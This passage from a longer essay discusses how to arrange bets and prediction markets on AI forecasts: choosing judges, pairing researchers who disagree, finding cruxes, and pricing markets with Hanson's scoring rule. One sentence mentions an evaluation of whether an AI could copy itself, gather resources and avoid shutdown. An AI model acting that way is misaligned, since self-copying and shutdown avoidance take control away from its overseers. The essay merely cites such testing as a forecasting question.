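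The choice of adjudicator depends partly on what they stand to gain. *Mantic Monday* explains that on the betting site Kalshi, a staff member decides. Polymarket lets holders of a cryptocurrency vote and takes money from those in the minority, so voters profit by guessing how the others will vote. The majority usually votes for the true answer, but in a close case it may not. For a bet between two people, one trusted person is simpler. AI models might help. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a forecaster consulted two of them while grading his own predictions. But one of those predictions would come true only if there was a game he personally considered better than an existing one, so nobody could bet against him on it unless they trusted his taste.

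### What precision costs

Filling in such a table takes time, and how much care is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Manifold ran a version of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* with prizes that traders could exchange for cash, but closed it because the criteria weren't good enough for that kind of market. The play-money version continued with the same wording. Two friends with $20 at stake can probably manage with one sentence of terms and a judge.

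Precise terms can also move a bet away from the original argument. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades a well-known set of AI forecasts, notes that the most concrete predictions are the easiest to grade. Any scorecard therefore favours claims with numbers over claims about strategy, which may matter more.

This drift matters even to bettors who care only about money, because it reduces what they can expect to gain. Ingrid gave the dishwashing robot a 90% chance and Dev gave it 60%. If they replaced their proposition with a more convenient measure that gives the same answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, Ingrid should give the new proposition a 74% chance and Dev 56%. Their disagreement would shrink from 30 points to 18, and the total they can expect to gain from a bet would fall by the same two-fifths. In general, a measure that is right with probability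 *a* multiplies the gap by 2*a* − 1.

The same formula applies to a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. If Ruth would answer the original question correctly 90% of the time, the gap shrinks only to 24 points, so Ingrid and Dev would do better to trust her than to use the convenient measure. This is the best argument for the broad discretion that Marcus and Brundage gave their judges. The argument assumes that Ruth's mistakes are as likely to help one side as the other. Two strangers have less reason to believe that about any judge, so they may reasonably prefer a worse measure that neither can influence.

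Before they sign, bettors can look for drift by describing a future in which they were right about the original question but lost the bet. Schaekermann and Homan could have imagined a fall of 5 points, and Brundage could have imagined an AI that did seven of the ten tasks. If such a future is easy to imagine, bettors can change the threshold or ask for better odds.

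## Finding and pairing people who disagree

In most of the offers described so far, someone wrote a proposition and waited for somebody to object. An organiser could instead find the disagreement first, by *pairing* people. She would write a list of propositions, ask many people privately how probable each one is, and look for large gaps between their answers. She would then propose a bet to two people whose answers were far apart, at odds between their two figures. Several organisations have tried parts of this procedure, but none seems to have carried it through to a bet.

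### Six researchers and four propositions

Suppose Ruth tries this in October 2026 with six colleagues, including Ingrid and Dev. She asks them about four propositions:

- Robot: a household robot unloads a dishwasher by the end of 2028, on the terms that Ingrid and Dev wrote.
- Puzzles: an AI scores at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness by the end of 2027.
- Labels: more than half of 200 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2028 use human-labelled data, under written rules.
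- Jobs: American unemployment reaches 8% in some month before the end of 2028.

| | Robot | Puzzles | Labels | Jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingrid | 90% | 97% | 30% | 15% |
| Luis | 75% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Dev | 60% | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| Jonas | 50% | 96% | 40% | 5% |
| Mei | 35% | 92% | 70% | 10% |
| Amara | 20% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Ruth decides that a bet is worth arranging only if two people are at least 30 points apart. She drops the puzzles because everyone expects an AI to reach 95% on them. Even Ingrid and Amara, who disagree most about them, would each expect to gain only $3.50 from a $100 pot.

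Luis's answer to the jobs question is so far from the rest of the group's that he could bet against almost any of them. An answer that far out may also mean he misread the question, so Ruth asks him to look again. He had been thinking of unemployment among recent graduates, so he changes his answer to 12%, and she drops this proposition too.

The group disagrees about the robot, and the number of bets depends on how Ruth pairs people. If she pairs the two extremes first and works inwards, Ingrid and Amara are 70 points apart and Luis and Mei are 40 apart, but Dev and Jonas are only 10 apart. If she instead pairs the highest of the upper three with the highest of the lower three, and continues downwards, all three pairs are 40 points apart. The gaps add up to 120 points however she matches the upper three with the lower three, so spreading them evenly produces an extra bet without reducing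 the total.

On labels, Luis and Dev are too close to the middle to bet with anyone except Amara, so Ruth can make only two pairs. She sets the price of each bet halfway between the pair's estimates.

| Proposition | Bets on it | Bets against it | Gap | Price | Stakes in a $100 pot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | Ingrid (90%) | Jonas (50%) | 40 points | 70% | $70 against $30 |
| Robot | Luis (75%) | Mei (35%) | 40 points | 55% | $55 against $45 |
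| Robot | Dev (60%) | Amara (20%) | 40 points | 40% | $40 against $60 |
| Labels | Amara (85%) | Jonas (40%) | 45 points | 62.5% | $62.50 against $37.50 |
| Labels | Mei (70%) | Ingrid (30%) | 40 points | 50% | $50 against $50 |

Each bettor expects to gain half the gap times the pot, which is $20 or slightly more. Ingrid and Dev's argument gave Ruth the proposition, but she doesn't pair them because each disagrees more with someone else. Dev was the doubter in that argument, but he bets on the robot when paired with Amara.

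Some of these gaps will shrink when people reconsider their answers. Because Ruth chooses pairs with large gaps, she tends to select pairs in which haste made one person's answer too high and the other's too low. If haste accounts for a fifth of the variance in the answers, a gap of 40 points should shrink to about 32 on average. Christiano doubled his estimate after one evening with olympiad problems, so Ruth should ask each pair for their figures again before she fixes the odds.

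Setting the price halfway between two people's estimates also gives them a reason to misstate those estimates. If Ingrid says 80% when she believes 90%, the price of her robot bet falls from 70% to 65%, and she expects to gain $25 instead of $20. But if she says 75%, her estimate is too close to Jonas's and they don't get to bet. She can't tell how low an estimate she can safely give unless she sees the other answers, which is a good reason for Ruth to keep the answers private.

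### Writing the menu

An organiser can look for propositions in public arguments. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, separates the two sides' reasoning into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. An organiser could turn many of the factual premises, and perhaps some of the causal ones, into propositions, but could do little with the moral ones. A survey by the research group AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Opinion was evenly split, but no event could show which side was right.

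Small groups can also help draft claims. For a Stanford event, Potts (2025, *Propel AI hands-on session*) planned an exercise in which groups would choose from five claims about AI, revise them if they liked, and score each from 0 to 100. One claim was that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2028. Another was that AI pets would make up 0.7% of American household pets in 2040, about the same share as rabbits. Potts set aside the last 15 minutes to collect the claims and scores, with or without names.

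His handout includes no results, so the AI Bookie's 2019 workshop remains better evidence that a group can turn a claim into a bet. Each group using the handout also gives a single score, which would hide the disagreements an organiser needs. Four people who answer 90, 80, 20 and 10 might settle on 50. Group members should each write down their own number before they start talking.

The space for revisions is a good idea, because even careful claims can contain mistakes. Potts claims that fewer people will work as software engineers in 2028 than in 2023, and gives the 2023 figure as 26.9 million. But the evidence printed below the claim gives that figure for 2022. If the true number was 28 million in 2023 and 27.5 million in 2028, both sides could claim to have won.

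A menu can ask for ranges as well as yes-or-no answers. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) published about 30 questions and promised to email people every January until 2030 to show how their predictions were doing. Half of the questions ask for a probability, and the others ask for a range that should contain the answer with 90% confidence. Carlini wanted people to check their own foresight, but ranges would also help an organiser, who could choose a bet's threshold after seeing them.

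Suppose Ruth asks Mei and Jonas what range they expect the best AI's score on some test to fall in next year. Mei says 40 to 60, and Jonas says 70 to 90. If each of them leaves a 5% chance that the score falls below their range and a 5% chance that it falls above, Mei is at least 95% sure that the score will be below 65, and Jonas is at least 95% sure that it will be above 65. Ruth could then offer them a bet on whether the score will exceed 65. If she had asked only whether it would exceed 30, or 95, she would have missed the disagreement, because Mei and Jonas would have given nearly the same answer.

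Once she has a draft, she can copy AI Impacts, which tests its questions on people who say aloud what they think the words mean. Language models may be able to do some of this checking, and *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) is one of several recent works on the idea. A model that suggests ten awkward readings of a proposition is useful even if eight are silly, since a person can dismiss those in a minute. Letting a model guess the probabilities that people would give would be much riskier. The same paper cites a Pew Research Center study on the broader question of whether AI can stand in for people in surveys, which Pew answered in the study's title with "Not really".

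### Whether researchers will answer

AI Impacts ran the latest edition of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. *Portfolio* reports 2,052 responses, or 10%, of which 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 edition got 2,778 responses from about 20,000 invitations. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question in 2023 answered it.

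Other organisations have persuaded experts to do more work than this. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute, counts 169 participants over four months: 80 *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on short-range questions, and 89 experts. The institute now also runs a standing panel on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the panel's fourth round of questions, from late 2025. The questions were detailed. For example, panellists predicted the best score on a set of hard programming problems, and the median expert's prediction for 2026 was 14%. MIT's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272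 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of risk.

Researchers evidently have opinions about the future of AI and will put numbers on them, so a lack of opinions can't be the main reason they don't bet. These surveys count less against the AI Bookie editors' claim that people need ready-made ideas, because the organisers wrote the questions. They are quite good evidence that researchers will answer ready-made questions.

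But answering a survey is much easier than betting, and respondents face no opponent and can't lose. The AI Impacts survey took about a quarter of an hour, and AI Impacts mentions paying respondents $50, or about $200 an hour. Most of the people it contacted still didn't answer, even though it wrote to them individually, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. It notes that a similar recent survey got a response rate of only 4%, though the two surveys also differed in other ways.

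Pairing also requires both people to accept, so a low acceptance rate leaves very few bets. Suppose Ruth had 1,580 answers and 5% of respondents would accept a bet. If she matched everybody first and asked afterwards, both people would accept in only one pair in 400, so 790 pairs would yield about two bets. If she instead put a box on the form for people who would consider betting, 79 people would tick it, and she could make up to 39 pairs. Some pairs would disagree too little or change their minds, but she would probably still get more than the column's three bets.

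### Where the gaps are

The size of a gap depends heavily on the deadline. Hadshar reports the 2022 tournament's median forecasts on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists.

| By | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 2 points |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 25 points |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85.0% | 10 points |

At most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered, so the figures are rough, but the pattern makes sense. Both groups thought 2030 was too early and 2100 was probably late enough. They disagreed about the years in between, and a bet on those years would take decades to settle.

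*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even wider gap. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. (These are famous problems in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize.) One person from each quarter would probably make an excellent pair, provided they invested the pot. If money elsewhere earns 7% a year, no gap between their forecasts can make up for 14 years in an interest-free escrow. An organiser would also need to ask for their forecasts again, because those from 2025 may already be out of date.

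People with very different views of the future may make similar predictions when deadlines are shorter. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later. Their forecasts may still have differed, since two groups can make different mistakes and get the same score. But the result fits Yudkowsky's worry that he and Christiano would look at the same graphs and arrive at nearly the same numbers.

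An organiser looking for people who disagree should probably invite both academics and researchers at the leading AI companies. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in 2025. Most expected AI agents to get better at programming, mathematics and eventually AI research, but they disagreed about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers were. The company researchers may, however, have inside knowledge or be barred from betting.

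A mailing list of conference authors could easily miss people from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few of them, because those companies now publish less at the conferences. Its respondents' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among respondents to its survey the year before. The two surveys define the milestone differently, but the 12-year gap suggests that respondents to one could be paired with respondents to the other for bets.

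An organiser has to give everyone the same wording before comparing their answers. AI Impacts got a median date of 2098 when it asked when machines could automate every occupation, but 2042 when it asked about a milestone that sounds similar. If one person answered the first question and another answered the second, the organiser might see a 56-year disagreement even if they agreed on both.

She also has to ask people what they themselves believe, not what they expect others to say. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. *Introducing LEAP* originally reported the average answer, 23%, as though it were the probability of rapid progress, and the institute corrected this after criticism. Someone certain that 23% of the panel will choose that scenario would answer 23%, but would see no chance of a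 majority choosing it.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute has also tried to find the questions that would do most to settle a dispute about AI. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about the danger of extinction and failed to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a follow-up adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. The participants were 11 "skeptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) and 11 "concerned" people (AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the field). Each gave a probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100.

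The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant for 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and then looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would change their estimates of the long-term danger.

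The participants and organisers thought of about 250 cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers chose around 11, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked everyone to spend ten minutes on each. They tested 33 questions this way and selected four for more careful wording and about an hour's thought. Ruth could use the same method, since it would be wasteful to define every term in a proposition before finding out whether people disagree about it.

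The organisers judged each crux by asking participants how probable the event was and how probable a catastrophe would be with and without it. For example, a concerned participant might put the catastrophe at 25% and the crux at 20%. She would lower her catastrophe estimate to 6.2% if the crux happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, these figures must average 25%, or her current estimate would be inconsistent with them. On average, she would expect her estimate to move about 7.5 points up or down. At least half the participants on each side had a question this informative, relative to their own starting estimate.

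The questions that mattered to one side mostly didn't matter to the other. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI systems pursue the goals people intended. The skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. The question expected to bring the sides closest together was whether METR, or a similar group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

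The discussions did little to change participants' estimates. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4 came out. The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed. The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, and people with milder views might have changed their estimates more.

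Rosenberg and colleagues found that much of the disagreement was about the more distant future. Both the concerned group and the skeptics thought AI would probably exceed people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force in the world was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

A question can be a good crux but a poor bet. If both sides give the METR finding a 20% chance, they can't bet on it, however much it would change their minds. Ingrid and Jonas are 40 points apart on the dishwasher, so they can bet on it, but they may learn nothing about any larger question from the result. An organiser who wants a bet to bear on a larger question could copy the institute's method and ask each person how the outcome would change some other belief. She would then look for a proposition that people disagree about and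 whose outcome would change their other beliefs, but there may be very few.

### When the disputants can run the test

Scientists who work together on a test also seem to change their minds only partly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers who had taken part in such projects reported whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said there was a change, 24% said there was none, and 41% said it was complicated. One researcher objected to the question, saying that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

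*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Two camps of psychologists disagreed about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The question was whether the overestimate is even larger when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority where they live.

Language models extracted and organised each camp's claims, identified the main disagreements and suggested experiments. The researchers refined the suggestions into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. Participants overestimated how common minority faces were, especially when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

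The institute's participants argued for two months about events that might be decades away, whereas the psychologists got data. This may explain much of why the two groups' views moved by different amounts, though the disputes also differ in almost every other way. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare their project with one run without AI, so their result doesn't show that the language models caused the convergence.

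Their method could still help an organiser. A model could read what two researchers have written, list the claims they disagree on, and draft a proposition for each. The researchers might also see an AI's draft as more neutral than one written by an opponent or by an editor with a side in the bet. Nobody has shown that such drafts make people more likely to bet.

### Proposing the bet

An organiser has several more choices to make when she approaches a pair. Nobody has properly tested any of these suggestions, but other projects have used some of them for similar purposes.

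| Choice | Suggestion | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names | Keep them private until both people are interested | Surveys often hide names; no comparison of private and public offers to bet |
| Stakes | Give people money that they can either bet or keep | Proposal; AI Impacts pays for answers, not bets |
| Drafting | The organiser writes the terms and both bettors correct them | The Forecasting Research Institute's staff turned ideas for cruxes into precise questions; having both bettors correct the terms is a proposal |
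| Credit | Publish many short bets in one joint article | The labelling bet became an article; the joint format is a proposal |
| Reply date | Allow two weeks | Proposal |

Keeping names private makes it easier to say no. Ruth could tell Ingrid only that a colleague gives the robot 50%, and name Jonas after both have shown interest. If either declines, nobody else needs to know. Carlini's form is anonymous unless people choose otherwise. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the 272 experts in the MIT study rated risks anonymously over three rounds, partly to reduce pressure to conform. They also saw each other's reasoning between rounds. An organiser of bets should share reasoning only after she has everyone's first answer.

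However, names can't stay hidden until the bet is placed. Jonas needs to find out whether Ingrid works with a robot company, and he should be free to withdraw once he knows. Pairing gives him some protection from adverse selection, because Ingrid didn't come looking for a bet. But he still learns that she gives the robot a 90% chance, and she may have a good reason for that estimate.

An organiser who supplies the stakes can include people who have little money or don't want to risk their own. She should give Ingrid and Jonas $100 each that is theirs to keep, and then invite Ingrid to stake $70 of it and Jonas $30. Ingrid would again need to be more than 70% sure of winning. If the organiser instead offered a $100 prize to whichever of them turned out to be right, both would accept at any odds, because neither could lose. Twenty pairs would cost $4,000, much less than the $100,000 or so that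 AI Impacts mentions paying respondents.

Academic credit is harder to provide. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presented the institute's project in the journal *Risk Analysis*, but the project's earlier report had given participants aliases. The psychologists had new experiments to publish, whereas two people who bet on an outcome in 2028 have only their argument to publish until then. A joint article could give each pair half a page for the terms, the odds and a paragraph from each side. Its authors would share the work of finding a publisher, and no pair would have to spend a year writing.

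A reply date matters because news can make an open proposal unfair. Suppose Jonas accepts on Monday and Ingrid has two months to decide. If a company demonstrates a capable robot in that time, she will accept the bet at 70%, which is now much too low. If the company goes bankrupt, she will decline. Ingrid benefits from the news in both cases, while Jonas bears the risk. A two-week deadline would limit this problem, and Ruth could also cancel the proposal and ask both of them for new figures if anything important happened before the second reply.

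## Markets that need no named challenger

However carefully Ruth pairs her colleagues, a bet falls through if either of them declines. She could instead sponsor a market on the dishwashing robot and let a computer program take the other side of each bet. This program, called a market maker, quotes a price at any hour, so Ingrid can bet as soon as she makes up her mind.

### How the program sets a price

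The program sells two kinds of share. A Yes share pays $1 if the robot passes the test by the deadline, and a No share pays $1 if it doesn't. A common pricing rule comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. If traders have bought *y* Yes shares and *n* No shares so far, the rule amounts to keeping a running total,

C = b · ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

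and charging each trader the amount by which her purchase raises it. The price of the next sliver of a Yes share is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

which people usually read as the market's probability that the event will happen. The sponsor chooses *b*. The larger it is, the more shares someone has to buy to move the price.

Suppose Ruth sets *b* at 100. Before anyone trades, *C* is $69.31 and a Yes share costs 50 cents. Ingrid thinks the robot has a 90% chance of passing and spends $80 on Yes shares. The price climbs as she buys, and she gets about 124 shares at an average of 65 cents. If the robot passes, she profits by about $44.

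Dev looks at the market a month later. He gives the robot a 60% chance, so he buys No shares until the price of Yes falls to 60 cents.

| | Buys | Pays | *C* afterwards | Price of Yes afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | | | $69.31 | 50 cents |
| Ingrid | 123.9 Yes shares | $80.00 | $149.31 | 77.5 cents |
| Dev | 83.3 No shares | $25.64 | $174.95 | 60 cents |

Ingrid and Dev are on opposite sides again, but they didn't have to find each other, agree on odds or bet at the same time. Ruth has taken in $105.64. If the robot passes, she owes Ingrid $123.87 and loses about $18. If it fails, she owes Dev $83.32 and gains about $22.

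However many people trade, Ruth's loss is *b* times the logarithm of the right answer's closing price divided by its opening price. If both answers open at 50%, she can lose at most *b* · ln 2, or $69.31, which happens if traders become certain of the right answer. Hanson points out that a sponsor expects to lose least by opening at her own estimate. If Ruth opened at 80% and that was the true chance, her expected loss would be at most about $50, but she could lose up to $161 if the robot failed.

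A sponsor can't save much by choosing a tiny *b*, because few people would study a question for such small winnings. With *b* at 10, Ruth would risk only $6.93, but that would also be the most Ingrid could win, even if she spent $80.

The subsidy also weakens the argument that sensible people shouldn't bet with each other. In a bet between two people, one side's gain is the other's loss, so each has reason to ask what the other knows. Ruth is willing to lose money to learn what her colleagues think, so well-informed traders can all expect to profit. An insider could still take some of her money, but she has limited the amount in advance.

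A program is especially useful when there are many questions and few people. In *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, Hanson, Twardy and colleagues (2016) describe plans for SciCast, a market on science and technology that was due to open in late 2013. They expected about 1,000 claims at a time and 3,000 users a month, or three users per claim. With so few users per claim, most would have struggled to find a willing opponent.

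At *b* = 100, markets on the AI Bookie's five seed bets would have cost the editors at most $347. But they would first have had to decide what counted as solving bias, because the program that sets the prices can't judge whether a vague claim has come true.

### Scientists who traded on replications

The best evidence that scientists will bet comes from markets on whether a published experiment would *replicate*, meaning that a new team repeating it would find the same effect. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, ran markets on 44 psychology studies, 23 in November 2012 and 21 in October 2014. They emailed invitations to a list of people interested in open science, and later to a list of people involved in the replications. For the first set, 49 people signed up and 47 traded; for the second, 52 signed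 up and 45 traded.

Each trader got $100 to bet with. The markets used Hanson's rule with the same *b* as Ruth's, so $10 moved a price from 50% to about 55%, and $100 moved it from 50% to 82%. Over two periods of two weeks each, the traders made 2,496 transactions. Even the least popular market had 18 traders.

The organisers had settled the propositions beforehand. One of them summarised each original hypothesis and sent the summary to the replicating team for comments and approval. A study normally counted as replicated if the new result pointed in the same direction as the original, with a *p*-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The organisers barred fourteen traders from trading on studies they were helping to replicate. When the first markets closed, the replicators of eight studies already knew their results, but they had promised to keep them secret.

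Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics*, did the same for 18 economics experiments, with 97 traders. They recruited the traders through a mailing list of experimental economists and the editorial boards of economics journals. For each experiment, the replicating team wrote a report with a section headed "Hypothesis to bet on" and sent a draft for comments to the original authors, who could therefore object to the wording before anyone bet on it.

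Camerer led another project, published in 2018, on 21 social science findings from *Nature* and *Science*. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled that project's results with those of the first two projects and a fourth. In all four, the organisers gave traders tokens and converted their winnings into money. The table counts a price as right if it was on the correct side of 50%, and compares the prices with a survey of the same traders and with always guessing the more common result.

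| Findings | Number with results | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Always guessing the commoner result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychology | 41 | 39% | 71% | 58% | 61% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four projects | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The economics result is less impressive than it looks. Every final price was at least 59%, so traders collectively expected all 18 experiments to replicate, and someone who believed every paper would have scored the same. Across all four projects, the markets clearly did better than guessing, but their advantage over the surveys in this count could easily be luck. Gordon and colleagues find a more reliable advantage when they measure how far each forecast was from the outcome. Markets were most useful as a warning. Of the 31 findings that traders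 collectively expected to fail, only three replicated.

The speed of the markets may matter more than their accuracy to anyone recruiting busy researchers. Gordon and colleagues found that prices made 65% of their eventual improvement in the first hour and 90% within a week.

### Which conditions differed from the column's

| Condition | AI Bookie | Replication markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opponent | Another researcher had to agree | A program always quoted a price |
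| Propositions | Bettors wrote or tightened them | Organisers wrote them and specialists checked them |
| Odds | None, so a bettor picked a side | Traders bought at any price they liked |
| Money | Apparently none | $100 each in the psychology markets |
| Work | Several months to a year of drafting | A few trades within two weeks |
| Wait | Five years for the labelling bet | About five months after the psychology markets closed |
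| Judgement | Readers had to classify papers | A statistical result decided |
| Publicity | Named people argued in print | The published results give prices and totals |
| Recruiting | Open invitations failed; personal ones produced three bets | Email invitations were enough |

The markets and the column differed in nearly every way, so this comparison can't show which condition mattered. The traders were also different people. Psychologists and economists on those mailing lists were already arguing about replication, and many probably had strong opinions about which findings were weak. Success was counted differently too. A trader who spent $2 on one study counted as a participant, while the column counted a bet only when two sides had written an article.

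The result is hard to interpret because a free $100 is a good reason to join a market, and nobody could lose their own savings. Neither Dreber and colleagues nor Camerer and colleagues say how many people received their emails. If 5,000 did, 49 sign-ups would be a response rate of about 1%.

Still, the markets show that researchers don't always need a personal approach from an editor or the reward of a published article to take positions on their colleagues' work. The markets also fit the AI Bookie editors' belief that people need ready-made propositions, since every trader got them. They don't show that the propositions would have been enough without the money, the program and the short wait. Testing that would mean offering similar researchers the same propositions and changing one condition at a time.

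To reduce the work of judging, Dreber and colleagues also suggest running markets on many studies and then replicating only a random few. This would help with AI predictions too. The labelling bet needed hundreds of readings of papers to settle one proposition. With twenty such propositions, an organiser could judge two chosen at random after trading closed and return the stakes on the rest. Traders would have to take all twenty seriously, because they wouldn't know which two would count. A later project, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used a market to help choose which experiments to repeat.

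### Who trades on AI

People can already trade on AI questions in large public markets. They use real money on Kalshi and Polymarket, and mostly a play currency called mana (Ṁ) on Manifold. *Mantic Monday* reported in early 2026 that prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars a month. But sports accounted for 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's.

The real-money AI questions tend to cover the next few weeks or months. The Information, in an article apparently from late 2025, reports that bets on the latest OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. Accrue's *Will Anthropic have the third-best AI model at the end of January* lists questions on which company would rank third that month. Struct's *Nothing ever happens AI edition* describes a question that ran from September to December 2025 and would resolve Yes if none of five AI milestones occurred. One milestone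 was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which takes place in July, so it could hardly have been reached in time.

Play-money questions are often about events further in the future, but may have only a handful of traders. The bet that Barnett and Besiroglu offered has two markets, one for each deadline.

| Question | Money | Traders | Amount shown | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
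| Barnett and Besiroglu win the 2026 version | Play | 17 | Ṁ754 | End of 2025 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu win the 2030 version | Play | 24 | Ṁ2,305 | End of 2029 |
| Talk of AGI becomes less fashionable | Play | 14 | Ṁ2,200 | End of 2026 |
| No AI milestone out of five | Real | 1,278 | $211,000 | End of 2025 |
| OpenAI has the third-best model | Real | Not given | $181,000 | End of January 2026 |

The figures for the first market on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* are from February 2025, and those for the second are from September 2024. Both men had conceded by then, and the prices implied an 8% and a 2% chance that they would win, so traders had little left to disagree about. Even so, the entire Ṁ754 was less than the Ṁ1,000 that Manifold was offering each new user, so a single newcomer could have moved that price a lot.

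On the other hand, 17 traders far outnumber the one person who accepted the 2026 version from Barnett and Besiroglu themselves. Play money makes it very easy to take a side. In Manifold's market on METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task AI can complete, one trader left a standing order for Ṁ10,000 of Yes at 59%, and someone soon bought Ṁ1,500 of No "just for kicks". A standing order works much like an open offer, and this one drew a response much faster than most offers between named people, but a purchase made for fun is weak evidence of what the buyer believes. Some traders aren't people. One Manifold account introduced itself in 2026 as three AI agents.

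Few of the busy markets cover the questions that AI researchers argue about most. *Mantic Monday* lists several of these questions, including whether making models larger will be enough to reach AGI, and notes that they are often distant, conditional or hard to judge. The same problems make them hard to bet on privately.

### Delay, wording and payment

Markets handle delay somewhat better than private bets, because a trader can sell before the question resolves. An earlier *Mantic Monday* column gives the example of someone who pays 50 cents for a share in a prediction about global temperatures in 2121. If warming over the first ten years supports her prediction, the price may rise to 80 cents, and she can sell. But this works only if evidence arrives gradually and she can find a buyer or a market maker with enough money.

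Waiting can also distort the price. If a market pays no interest and money earns 7% a year elsewhere, even someone certain that an event won't happen in the next four years should pay no more than 76 cents for a No share that pays $1. The price of Yes could then stay at 24 cents because no one would have a reason to correct it. Putting the stakes in an index fund would mostly solve this, as it does for private bets, though according to the column it probably wouldn't be enough over a century. At 5% a year, the fund alone would multiply a trader's money by 131 in that time, and correcting a 5% error in the price would raise that only to 138.

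Disputes about wording are at least as common in markets as in private bets. In a poll reported on Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, METR's staff put the chance of an ambiguous result for a similar question at around 40%. Real-money sites also have disputes when a source changes its figures. Kalshi ran a market on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled by a major news report. *The New York Times* published one figure that night and a higher one the next day, and Kalshi used the first.

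Some bets depend on what one person or company decides to say. The head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase recited five words at the end of a call with investors because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. According to The Information, bettors on Kalshi and Polymarket put the chance that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year at 11% to 15%. OpenAI could settle that bet with a press release, regardless of what its models could do.

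A market can't pay people after a catastrophe either. In September 2024, a Manifold question on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030 was priced at 7%. Holders of Yes shares can profit only by selling them before any such catastrophe, so the price can't be read as a probability in the ordinary way.

### What a personal bet adds

A price conveys very little about why people disagree. When Dev pushed the robot market from 77.5% to 60%, Ingrid could see that somebody doubted the robot, but she couldn't tell whether the doubt was about the cutlery or the deadline, because traders can explain themselves in the comments but don't have to. The labelling bettors did have to answer each other's arguments, and they found that they agreed about the habits of engineers.

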